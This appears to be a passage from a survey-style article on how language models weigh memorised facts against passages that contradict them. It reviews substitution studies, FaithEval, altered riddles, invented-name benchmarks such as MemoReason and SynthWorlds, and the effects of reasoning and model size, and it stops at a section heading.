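| None (original) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | Same type, from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | Same type, with a chosen level of fame | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
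| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Type swap | A different type | The United Nations | 16% | Not measured |

For the last two columns, Longpre and colleagues graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves. A replacement counted as fluent if it fitted the grammar of the passage. "Answer found" is how often the words a grader picked as the answer matched the program's expected answer. Corpus substitution is the main test. Alias substitution is a control because it edits the passage without changing the fact, and type swaps are deliberately nonsensical.

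Most of the experiments used Google's T5, which Longpre and colleagues trained further on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. During this training, a search program supplied one document with each question, and the document didn't always contain the answer. In the test, T5 always received a passage containing either the old or the new answer. Because of the further training, "memory" here includes answers that T5 picked up from the training questions as well as facts from pre-training.

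With corpus substitution, this model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the old answer in up to 20% of cases, depending on the set of questions. A second model, trained on questions about news articles (NewsQA), gave the old answer in up to 75% of cases.

### The memorisation ratio

Longpre and colleagues summarise the replies in one number, the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = old / (old + new)

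Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives the old answer 30 times, the new answer 50 times and some other answer 20 times. Its memorisation ratio, which excludes the 20 other answers, is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%.

Leaving out the other answers can hide how rarely a model follows the passage. A model with 3 old answers, 5 new ones and 92 others also has a ratio of 37.5%, although it followed the passage only 5% of the time. The ratio can also fall even if the model follows the passage no more often. If 20 of the 30 old answers in the first example became other wrong answers, the ratio would drop to 10 / (10 + 50), or 16.7%, but the model would still give the new answer 50 times.

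Extractive models can only copy a phrase from the passage. Because the program had removed the old answer, these models could hardly return it, and their memorisation ratio was close to zero. But at least 15% of their replies were "other", and 27% were on NewsQA, even though they had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "other" replies that T5 gave to the corpus substitutions. Nineteen were invented answers that didn't appear in the passage, and seven were unrelated phrases from it. Five were different answers that the passage also supported. Five more were rewordings of the new answer, three were rewordings of the old one, and one fitted no category.

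Some of these replies were correct, and some probably came from memory. In one altered passage, "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". Nothing about Chile suggests a bird, so the model was probably relying on some knowledge of the Spanish phrase, but its reply doesn't count as an old answer.

T5 was also usually less confident after the passage was altered. On the training questions, it was more confident in its answer to the original passage than in its answer to the altered one 74% of the time, and 87% of the time when the second answer was "other". If the edits had no effect on confidence, the figure would be about 50%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a system could decline to answer when its confidence is low, though they point out that this replaces wrong answers with no answers and leaves the model just as likely to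 ignore the passage.

A low memorisation ratio can also mean that the model never knew the fact. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage present, but it could have copied those answers. A model that never knew whom the United States fought can copy "Germany" from the original passage and "Taiwan" from the altered one. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises this possibility for some questions with ratios between 0 and 0.2. It calculates a separate ratio for each question by varying the passage. This shows which facts the model keeps answering from memory, but a ratio near zero can still mean that it didn't know the fact. Asking the question without any passage would help to show whether it did.

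### Familiar questions, larger models and worse retrieval

The ratio depended heavily on whether T5 had seen the answer while training on Natural Questions.

| Questions | Memorisation ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, used in training | 29.5% |
| New questions, answer appears in the training set | 27.1% |
| New questions, answer does not appear there | 1.5% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% |

The fall from 27.1% to 1.5% suggests that the later training caused much of the reliance on memory. Every row covers only questions the model could answer from the original passage, so a general inability to find answers doesn't explain the difference. But answers missing from the training set may also be more obscure, and T5 may have learned fewer of them in pre-training.

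Model size also mattered. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, both on the training questions and on new questions with familiar answers. It also rose for the largest models on questions with unfamiliar answers. Larger models memorize more, so they have more old answers to give. This experiment can't show whether they are also more likely than a small model to give an answer they have memorized when the passage contradicts it.

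To test the effect of retrieval, the researchers trained T5 on batches of documents that the search program had ranked lower and lower. They measured the quality of each batch by how often its documents contained the correct answer. Training on worse documents led to a higher memorisation ratio in the test, even though the test passages always contained an answer. A model that often sees documents without the answer has to learn to answer from memory. The ratio became very small when the training passages always contained the answer, and also when the training data included substituted passages.

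Those models read one passage at a time, but many retrieval systems supply several. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) applied substitution to a model that combines many passages. Memorisation was still 2 to 15% when the answer was changed in every passage. When it was changed in only some, the model tended to favour the original answer, but this result is harder to interpret because the unedited passages also supported that answer.

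### FaithEval

Swapping one name often leaves a passage that no person would have written. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite passages or write new ones, so that several paragraphs of text support the false information. FaithEval has about 4,900 questions in three tasks. The last column gives GPT-4o's own score.

| Task | Questions | What the passage contains | Expected reply | GPT-4o |
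| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Related details, but no answer | "unknown" | 59.7% |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Documents with different answers | "conflict" | 93.2% |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Evidence for a false answer | The false answer | 47.5% |

One unanswerable question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, because the passage has those figures only for 2015. In an inconsistent example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another. The counterfactual questions come from a school science test. For one about why a tree branch floats on water, GPT-4o wrote an article about the magnetic properties of wood, and the expected answer is that wood is magnetic.

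A second model checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. For the first two tasks, three paid workers also judged the passages, and a majority had to approve each one. Every prompt told the model being tested to use only the context. For the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks, the prompt also told the model when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

Only the counterfactual task directly tests whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. The answer "sharing cars" to the Dallas question probably comes from misreading the passage and using the 2015 figures. The answer "Richard Parker" may come from memory of the novel or from the first document.

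Ming and colleagues tested 18 chat models, all released by September 10, 2024, so the scores are a historical baseline. Without any passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the counterfactual task's science questions correctly, which means nearly all the false passages contradicted an answer it could give unaided. With those passages, it chose the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time, while people scored 95% on a sample. The gap is strong evidence that the model's prior knowledge interfered. But accuracy alone doesn't show how often the model answered from memory, because the questions had three to five options and some errors may have been options that neither the passage nor memory supported. Separate counts of answers matching memory, the passage or neither would have shown this.

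Scores on the other two tasks varied greatly between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.1% on the unanswerable task, the highest of any model, and 94.4% on the inconsistent one. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 7.4% and 4.0%, although it answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages. Its unanswerable score was low partly because of the marking, and rose to 25.3% when Ming and colleagues also accepted phrases such as "no information". But the longer list of accepted phrases included the word "not" on its own, so some wrong answers may have been counted as correct.

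Asking for reasoning improved results on both tasks, but the best score on the unanswerable task was still only 71.8%. The extra instruction about conflicts lowered accuracy on passages with no contradiction, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

### Famous riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a prisoner must choose between a burning room, a room with an assassin, and a room with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third room is the safest, because the lion must be dead. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the first room to an empty one and the lion's fast to three days. Now the first room is the safest, and the familiar answer is wrong because the lion is still alive.

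They altered 30 riddles in this way, changing a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave both versions to nine models ten times. No model used an extended reasoning mode. They also tested 100 adults, who answered six questions each. The table shows the averages and the results for five of the models. The recall figures, in the first column after the names, come from a separate test in which the models saw the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

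| | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Average of all nine models | – | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

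The recall test, which measured how closely a model could reproduce each riddle, connects these errors to memory. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddles and fell by 24% on the altered ones. But a model can recall a riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones.

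Fascendini and colleagues report that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. A model could make such an error without recalling the original riddle, if it had learned that questions of this form usually need a clever reply and invented a new one. The comparison with people also needs care, because they excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has heard the lion riddle before might make the same mistake as the models.

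Some altered riddles still allow the familiar answer. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays a night and leaves on Sunday, because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday. His horse could still be called Sunday, and the scoring behind these figures accepts that answer. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. To address this problem, they reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. The eleven models they tested, which included GPT, Gemini and Claude models from October 2024 to May 2025, were much less accurate on the altered puzzles than on the originals. Among five open models, Qwen 2.5 7B did best with 74 correct answers, and Mistral 7B did worst with 33.

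The same kind of error could matter in medicine. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, July 2025) tested models on altered puzzles and ethics cases. Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work, describes two of them. One is the old puzzle in which a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon refuses to operate because "he's my son". The usual solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The altered text said the father was the surgeon, but some models still answered that it was the mother. In the usual version of the other case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal.

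Soffer and colleagues ran each question ten times on seven models, according to an extract from their study quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Neither account gives error rates, so these cases show that the mistake happens but not how often. The transfusion case is still the most worrying example here, because a doctor would expect a model to take a detail like consent from the patient's notes.

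### Faulty passages and reasonable doubt

When a model doesn't give the new answer, the passage may be at fault, because some automatic substitutions produce nonsense. In one example from Longpre and colleagues, the question is what lies east of the Jordan River, and the answer is the country of Jordan. The program replaced "Jordan" with "His Airness", apparently because it had linked the country's name to the basketball player Michael Jordan. It changed the river's name too, so the passage described "the His Airness River" while the question still used the name Jordan. In another example, the program replaced the number of farmers in the United States with "1000 sq metres". The model answered "757,900", the number of agricultural workers in the same sentence, which was wrong but was a count of people, as the question required.

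Graders found the expected answer in 91% of the original passages and 82% of the corpus substitutions, so bad edits might lower a careful reader's accuracy by roughly nine points. T5 had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, but afterward it rarely gave the new answer more than half of the time. Bad edits can explain part of that drop, but probably not most of it.

Alias substitution is another check because it changes the text without contradicting anything. At least 15% of T5's replies were still "other" after it. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that 16 were the old answer in different words, which is correct here, but many of the rest were real errors. A study that reports only the total drop in accuracy after a substitution will count such errors as conflicts with memory. In their survey of such studies, Shaier and colleagues note that substitution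 can damage a passage's grammar, which alone may lower scores. For their own tests, they hid the answer in each passage and had a small language model fill the gap, which should produce replacements that fit the surrounding words better. The edit can still contradict nearby details, and the old name can remain in places the program didn't edit, such as a document's title.

A more difficult problem is that a fluent passage can still deserve doubt. Taiwan was under Japanese rule in 1917, and Japan was on the same side as the United States, so a reader who knows this has good reason to suspect a mistake. Longpre and colleagues accept that such doubt can be reasonable for their type swaps. When they replaced a date or number with a name or place, T5 gave the old answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They suggest that this tendency may partly protect models against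 obviously false documents. A high memorisation ratio on such passages could reflect sensible rejection of their claims, but a model that didn't use the passages at all would produce the same ratio.

The correct answer depends on what the user wants. Shaier and colleagues argue that a relevant passage should always take priority over memory, because the world changes after training. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety and security tests that includes FaithEval, also requires models to follow a false premise in the passage. That requirement is reasonable when the prompt tells the model to use only the passage, as FaithEval's does. But the T5 experiments gave no such instruction, and without one, a model that follows a false passage can mislead the user.

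Even with the instruction, the magnetic wood question is odd. The model has to choose the statement that best explains why a branch floats, and magnetism would not explain this even if wood were magnetic. Ming and colleagues report that only 68.9% of the counterfactual passages contain the exact wording of the expected answer. When they rescored the models on those passages alone, most still did much worse than they had without a passage. Missing wording doesn't explain the result, but some of the errors may still come from faulty reasoning in the passages rather than a failure to interpret them.

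The best reply to a doubtful passage often gives both answers, for example by saying that the document names Taiwan but the United States actually fought Germany. The tests would score this reply differently. The exact matching that Longpre and colleagues used would count it as "other" and leave it out of the memorisation ratio, whereas FaithEval accepts any reply that mentions the expected answer and so could count it as fully faithful. Shaier and colleagues cite a proposal that models should always give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. A test could then mark the two separately and show whether a model that answers "Germany" from memory also picked up "Taiwan" from the passage.

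## Replacing real names with invented ones

Invented names avoid the reasonable doubts that a passage about the United States fighting Taiwan can raise. If a passage reads "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights", a model's memory contains nothing about Zogloxians, so it can neither supply the answer nor contradict it. Researchers can therefore give a model two versions of the same text, one with real names and one with invented ones, and compare its scores:

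familiarity advantage = accuracy with real names − accuracy with invented names

If the two versions are otherwise equally hard, a positive difference estimates how much the model gained from already knowing the subject.

Something renamed can still be recognisable from its new name or from other details. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that renaming Tokyo "Torioka" still suggests Japan, and that a mountain 8,848 metres tall is recognisably Everest whatever its name.

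### Invented people in one-sentence passages

Reading tests used this idea before large language models existed. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, cite one from 2015 that replaced names with abstract markers to test reading rather than knowledge of the world. They applied the idea to knowledge conflicts, starting with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly without a passage, and wrote three versions of each item.

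| Set | Passage | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Contradicting | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? |
| Imaginary | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? |

The models, all from 2023, were two versions of GPT-3.5 (which then ran ChatGPT), GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They had to copy the answer from the passage or reply "None" if it wasn't there. All of them did almost perfectly on the supported and imaginary sets, so they could read the sentences. On the contradicting set, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 on F1, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The false facts hardly affected LLaMA 2, Mixtral, or GPT-4 with its other prompt, which stressed that the answer must be an exact extract from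 the text.

Memory lowered the scores mainly by making models decline to answer. Basmov and colleagues read the errors on these plain statements and found that 93% were refusals. The other 7% were answers from memory, such as "The Euro" where the passage gave the Deutsche Mark.

### Hypothetical statements

Basmov and colleagues then reworded the passages so that they no longer answered the question. In some versions, the Zogloxians "did not" fight for women's rights, were "unlikely" to have done so, or "might have". In two others, the claim was conditional, for example that they would have fought for women's rights if they had belonged to a progressive society. The question was still what the Zogloxians fought for, so the correct reply was "None".

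Most models handled "did not" well, though Mixtral had trouble with it. "Unlikely" caused more errors, especially for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and every model did much worse on "might have" and the conditionals. In about 95% of its errors, GPT-3.5 answered "women's rights" or the equivalent, as if the passage had stated it as fact. Because the Zogloxians are invented, the models had no memorised facts about them, so these errors come from misreading the passage.

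Memory also affected the answers when the hypothetical statements were about real people and things. Models were more likely to copy the answer and overlook the "might have" when a statement matched what they had memorised, and more likely to decline to answer when it contradicted that. Declining was correct here, so most models scored higher on false hypotheticals than on those with invented names, though Basmov and colleagues describe them as often right for the wrong reasons. LLaMA 2 was an exception because it tended to give the memorised answer instead of declining. These gaps were largest for "might have" and the conditionals, and they appeared even in models that had seemed unaffected by memory on plain statements.

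Outright answers from memory made up 22% of the errors on the contradicting set. For example, one model was given a passage stating that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency now and answered "Euro". Such answers were most common with negated statements, perhaps because models fall back on memory when they detect that the passage gives no answer. With conditionals, memory mostly affected whether the model copied from the passage or declined to answer. Each condition had only 50 items and the models are old, so these effects may differ in size in current systems. Still, a test with only real names could not have separated misreading from the influence of memory.

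### MemoReason's paired documents

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to whole documents and recent models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document, giving 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

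Replacing every name and number at random would produce nonsense, so each document has its own rules. If a text mentions fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and new values must stay fairly close to the old ones to avoid impossibilities such as a lifespan of 800 years. A solver chooses numbers and dates that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and Tighidet and colleagues checked on Wikipedia and the web that they didn't exist. They also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the original person even under a new name. Claude drafted the questions too, but the 15 reviewers had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs.

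There are four types of question. Extractive questions ask for a fact stated in the document, arithmetic questions need a calculation, temporal questions involve dates or durations, and inference questions need some other kind of reasoning. In one fictitious document, a place called Velanthor regains its freedom in 1938 and a new government forms in 1949, and the question is how many years passed between the two. Each type has three classes, based on what happens to the correct answer.

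| Answer class | Effect of the replacement | Correct reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant | The answer changes with the names or numbers | The new answer |
| Invariant | The document changes but the answer doesn't | The original answer |
| Refusal | Neither version contains the answer | "Cannot be determined" |

Variant questions show whether a model can find or work out a new answer. Invariant questions show whether an unfamiliar document is harder to use even when the answer stays the same. Refusal questions test whether familiar names lead a model to answer from memory when the document doesn't help. Every prompt included an instruction to use only the document.

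### Where accuracy fell

All nine models lost accuracy on variant questions. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | All questions, real names | All questions, invented names | Variant reasoning questions | Variant extractive questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | −6.6 | −5.0 |
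| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 | −9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | −7.8 | −6.0 |

The reasoning column combines arithmetic, temporal and inference questions, and every drop in it is statistically significant. The largest drop on any one question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions. Tighidet and colleagues quote this figure in their summary, but it is based on 100 original questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points. A drop of about 7 points is more typical. For the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

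Extractive questions need no reasoning, yet several models' scores fell about as much on them as on the reasoning questions. Familiarity therefore seems to help models find and report a fact as well as reason about it. Marking errors could also explain a little of the loss. A second language model marked any answer that didn't match exactly, using the question and the expected answer but not the document. Its training may let it link two real names for the same company, but not two invented ones. However, its verdicts agreed with a person's on all 200 answers checked.

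On invariant reasoning questions, the change in score ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. For three of the models, Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only the names or only the numbers and dates. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when the names changed and 0.6 when the numbers and dates did. Qwen3.5 35B lost 1.7 points with new names and 4.5 with new numbers and dates, so OLMo seems more sensitive to names and Qwen to numbers and dates.

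The refusal questions gave no clear result. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more willing to guess when the names are real. If so, models should do better on these questions with invented names, but on the reasoning questions that called for a refusal, five of the nine did slightly worse.

Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents with only some of the names and numbers replaced. Such a document attaches false claims to real names, so it conflicts with what the model remembers as well as being less familiar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% with everything real to 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% with everything replaced. Six of the seven models tested this way recovered 0.4 to 0.9 points from their lowest score. This is consistent with conflicts doing some extra harm, but the recoveries are small, and Tighidet and colleagues don't treat them as statistically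 established. Most of the loss remained when everything was replaced and nothing real was left to conflict with memory.

### Few answers came directly from memory

Tighidet and colleagues found that when models answered questions about the fictitious documents incorrectly, they rarely gave the answer that was correct for the original document. Such answers made up between 1.0% and 3.2% of the errors on reasoning questions, depending on the model, and at most 1.0% on extractive ones. The simplest explanation for the drops would be that models skip the reasoning and recall the answer, which Tighidet and colleagues call the Strong Parametric Shortcut Hypothesis. If that were right, the wrong answers would often match the original ones.

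Invented names might have hidden the effect, since nothing in a document about Velanthor would prompt a model to recall the real place. Tighidet and colleagues therefore also tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The share of wrong answers that matched the original was still only 2.0% to 3.2%. This is strong evidence against direct recall as the main cause of errors on these reasoning questions.

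The evidence is weaker for recall in general. Many of the answers come from combining details in the document, such as the number of years between two events, and the result may never have appeared in a model's training data. A plain fact about a real person or company is much easier to memorise, but the results for real names with changed values cover only the reasoning questions. The articles are famous enough that they were probably in the training data, but that doesn't show that a given model can recall a given detail.

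### How familiarity can help without recall

Knowing a subject can help a reader even when they don't know the answer. Someone who knows who flew on which Apollo mission can follow a dense paragraph about those missions more easily, and will notice if a calculation gives an absurd result. Invented names may also be harder for a model to process, because it probably has to split them into several tokens that rarely occur together.

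Gu and colleagues observed models using background knowledge in a different task, to choose links rather than to answer questions. A model starts on one encyclopedia page and has to reach another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. In 48% of its steps with real names, it mentioned something in its written reasoning that had not appeared on any page so far. One model, looking for the Brussels area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels.

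If familiarity works this way, we might expect the most famous subjects to show the largest drops. Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a document's names appear in the searchable training text of OLMo 3 7B Think and how much the model's accuracy fell (r = −0.10). In a test on capitals, Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 models relied more on memory for countries with frequently mentioned names, but they were measuring which answer a model gives when its memory and the text disagree. The cause of the MemoReason drops is still unknown.

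SynthWorlds also produced a contrary result. Gu and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model write documents about them under invented names. They then put the real names back, so the two versions have the same sentences with different names. Each question combines facts from two to four documents. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 scores.

| What the model had | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
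| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Ten documents, including all the necessary ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches, with reasoning between them | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |

With all the necessary documents in the prompt, the model did slightly better on invented names. The three other models tested this way gained more, between 4.9 and 10.3 points. GPT-OSS 20B, which had lost about three points overall on MemoReason, gained the most.

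Gu and colleagues suggest that memory distracts a model from documents about real things. Scoring may also matter, because F1 counts the words an answer shares with the expected one. A model loses points for giving a real place or person a different but correct name, while an invented name usually has only one form. MemoReason's judge would accept the other name. The two tests also treat numbers differently. SynthWorlds shifts all dates by a fixed amount and leaves out other figures, such as populations and measurements, while MemoReason replaces them with new values. Details of the test may therefore determine whether familiar names help or hurt a model that has been given the right text.

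When the model had to rely on a search, real names again gave a large advantage. Part of the reason was the search system, which also uses a language model. Its top five results contained 56.1% of the necessary documents when the names were real and 45.0% when they were invented. A company that uses RAG on documents containing its internal project names could have the same problem, and the search failure would look like poor reading by the model if nobody checked what the search had returned.

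### CofCA and the problem of unmatched questions

An earlier benchmark, *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reported a much larger effect of familiarity. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to replace names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, and reworded the passages by translating them into Chinese and back. A language model then wrote new questions that take two, three or four steps to answer. GPT-4 matched the expected answer exactly on 69.9% of questions from HotpotQA, an established test built on Wikipedia, but on 53.1% of the new two-step questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to memorised Wikipedia facts.

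Tighidet and colleagues object that the two scores come from different passages and different questions. Harder new questions alone could explain the gap. The design also rules out a test for direct recall, because a question written for a rewritten passage has no real-world answer to compare with the model's errors.

A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this objection. They rewrote another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA itself. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after the replacements and 63.5% after the wording was changed too. The total drop of 7.9 points is less than half the headline gap of 16.8 and close to the losses on MemoReason's variant questions. The questions may still have differed, since Wu and colleagues say they wrote two-step questions for these passages too.

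CofCA's passages also keep some real names. In one example, a fictitious Alice Brown coaches China's national basketball team, which conflicts with what a model may have learned about the real coach. A low score on such a passage could be due to the conflict, the unfamiliar facts or both.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning might reduce a model's reliance on memory by letting it check the passage, or increase it by helping it recall more. Without a passage, reasoning does help recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that it lets models answer simple factual questions they could hardly ever answer directly. They attribute this both to the extra computation that more tokens allow, whatever the tokens contain, and to writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered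 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not give directly. But across 30 models that Li tested with and without reasoning, it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average and in some cases lowered it by as much as 11, largely because the reasoning versions declined more questions.

When models are given a passage, reasoning improves their accuracy, but they still do better with familiar names. Tighidet and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons in writing, with the Instruct version, which doesn't. On the reasoning questions, Think outscored Instruct by 15.0 points with real names and 12.6 points with invented ones, so Think's advantage from real names was 2.4 points larger. Almost all of that difference comes from the refusal questions, where invented names made Think worse and Instruct better. On variant questions, invented names lowered both models' scores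 by nearly the same amount.

Users can set how much GPT-OSS 20B reasons. Its accuracy on both kinds of document rose from low to medium effort and fell again at high. The familiarity advantage was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at medium and high, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Basmov and colleagues found that asking older models for step-by-step reasoning helped some of them with negated and hypothetical statements and harmed others.

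A model's written reasoning can also reveal a conflict between the passage and its memory that doesn't show in the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested R1, a reasoning model, and V3, a similar model without the reasoning training, on 100 questions with false passages written by GPT-4o-mini. Both gave the passage's answer 78% of the time. In one passage, the Arctic Circle crossed Norway at Oslo. R1 wrote that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north, far south of the circle, and that the passage might be mistaken. It still answered "Oslo", because the question was based on the passage.

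When the passage was irrelevant, R1 declined to answer 94% of the time and V3 93%. R1 did so even though it wrote about six times as much reasoning as with a false passage, which gave it plenty of opportunity to recall an answer.

### Familiar texts in reading benchmarks

Many reading benchmarks use Wikipedia articles or published novels, which models have often seen in training, along with summaries and discussions of them. The question-only tests described earlier can show how much a model answers without reading the text. MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the text, but Gu and colleagues cite a later result in which Llama 3.3 70B scored over 26 on F1 with no documents. They add that even some benchmarks described as synthetic use existing content, such as novels, and so have the same weakness.

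Choosing questions that current models get wrong helps only for a while. ToolQA, from 2023, included mathematics problems that ChatGPT had failed, and Gu and colleagues report that newer models may have memorised many of the answers. A benchmark that can generate new material stays useful for longer. Both SynthWorlds and MemoReason can produce new names and documents if the published ones end up in training data. NeoQA, which Tighidet and colleagues cite, uses invented news events.

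Tests of very long documents can avoid the problem by hiding an invented fact in a lot of other text. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, the hidden sentence is about a user who is convinced that the strength of their WiFi determines their mood, and the question is what affects the user's mood most. A model could not have learned that answer in training. But this kind of test measures only whether a model can find one sentence, whereas SynthWorlds questions require facts from several documents in a collection of about 1.5 million tokens. Long texts also cause failures unrelated to memory. On the WiFi question, R1 stopped mid-reasoning and produced an unrelated explanation, in Chinese, of a Java design pattern.

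## Conditions under which memory wins

How often a model answers from memory depends on the model, the fact, the passage and the phrasing of the question. Much of the evidence comes from the world-capitals prompts, such as the one that gives London as the capital of Poland. These prompts are useful because the models in the original experiments gave either the passage's answer or the memorised one at least 80% of the time.

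Yu and colleagues ran those experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated them on 31 models, adding larger Pythia models and two recent open families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (up to 32 billion parameters) and Mistral's Ministral-3 (up to 14 billion). They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and smaller sets of prompts about five other kinds of fact.

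### Larger models, and facts that small models never knew

Larger models answered from memory more often. The table gives the average share of memorised answers and its rank correlation with model size. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the models by size and by share gives the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Kind of fact | Memorised answers | Correlation with size |
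| --- | --- | --- |
| World capitals | 30% | 0.48 |
| Official languages | 58% | 0.43 |
| Athletes' sports | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book authors | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founders | 7% | 0.81 |
| All | 24% | 0.53 |

This pattern arises partly because larger models know more. Several small models recalled none of the book authors, so they had no remembered answer to give instead of the one in the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the same facts without a false statement in the prompt, recall rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base models. The correlation with size is weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models knew. The high correlations for authors and founders therefore probably reflect knowledge as much as any preference for memory. A fairer comparison would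 use only the facts that each model can recall unaided.

Some small models apparently just copied whatever city the prompt named. Fouilhé and colleagues negated the statement in the prompt, as in "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of the two cities. The smallest Pythia model gave the city in the prompt the higher probability 97% of the time, against 96% with the original statement. In the 12-billion-parameter model, negation lowered the figure from 51% to 9%.

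*Better and Worse with Scale* reports a related pattern in Pythia and another open family, Cerebras-GPT. The largest models were four times as resistant to false claims in the prompt as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens from it, so larger models aren't simply less influenced by the prompt.

The trend is also uneven within model families. In questions about capitals, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters answered with the memorised city more often than the versions with 6.9 and 12 billion. Among the Qwen3 chat models, the correlation between size and memorised answers about capitals was only 0.14.

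### Familiar names

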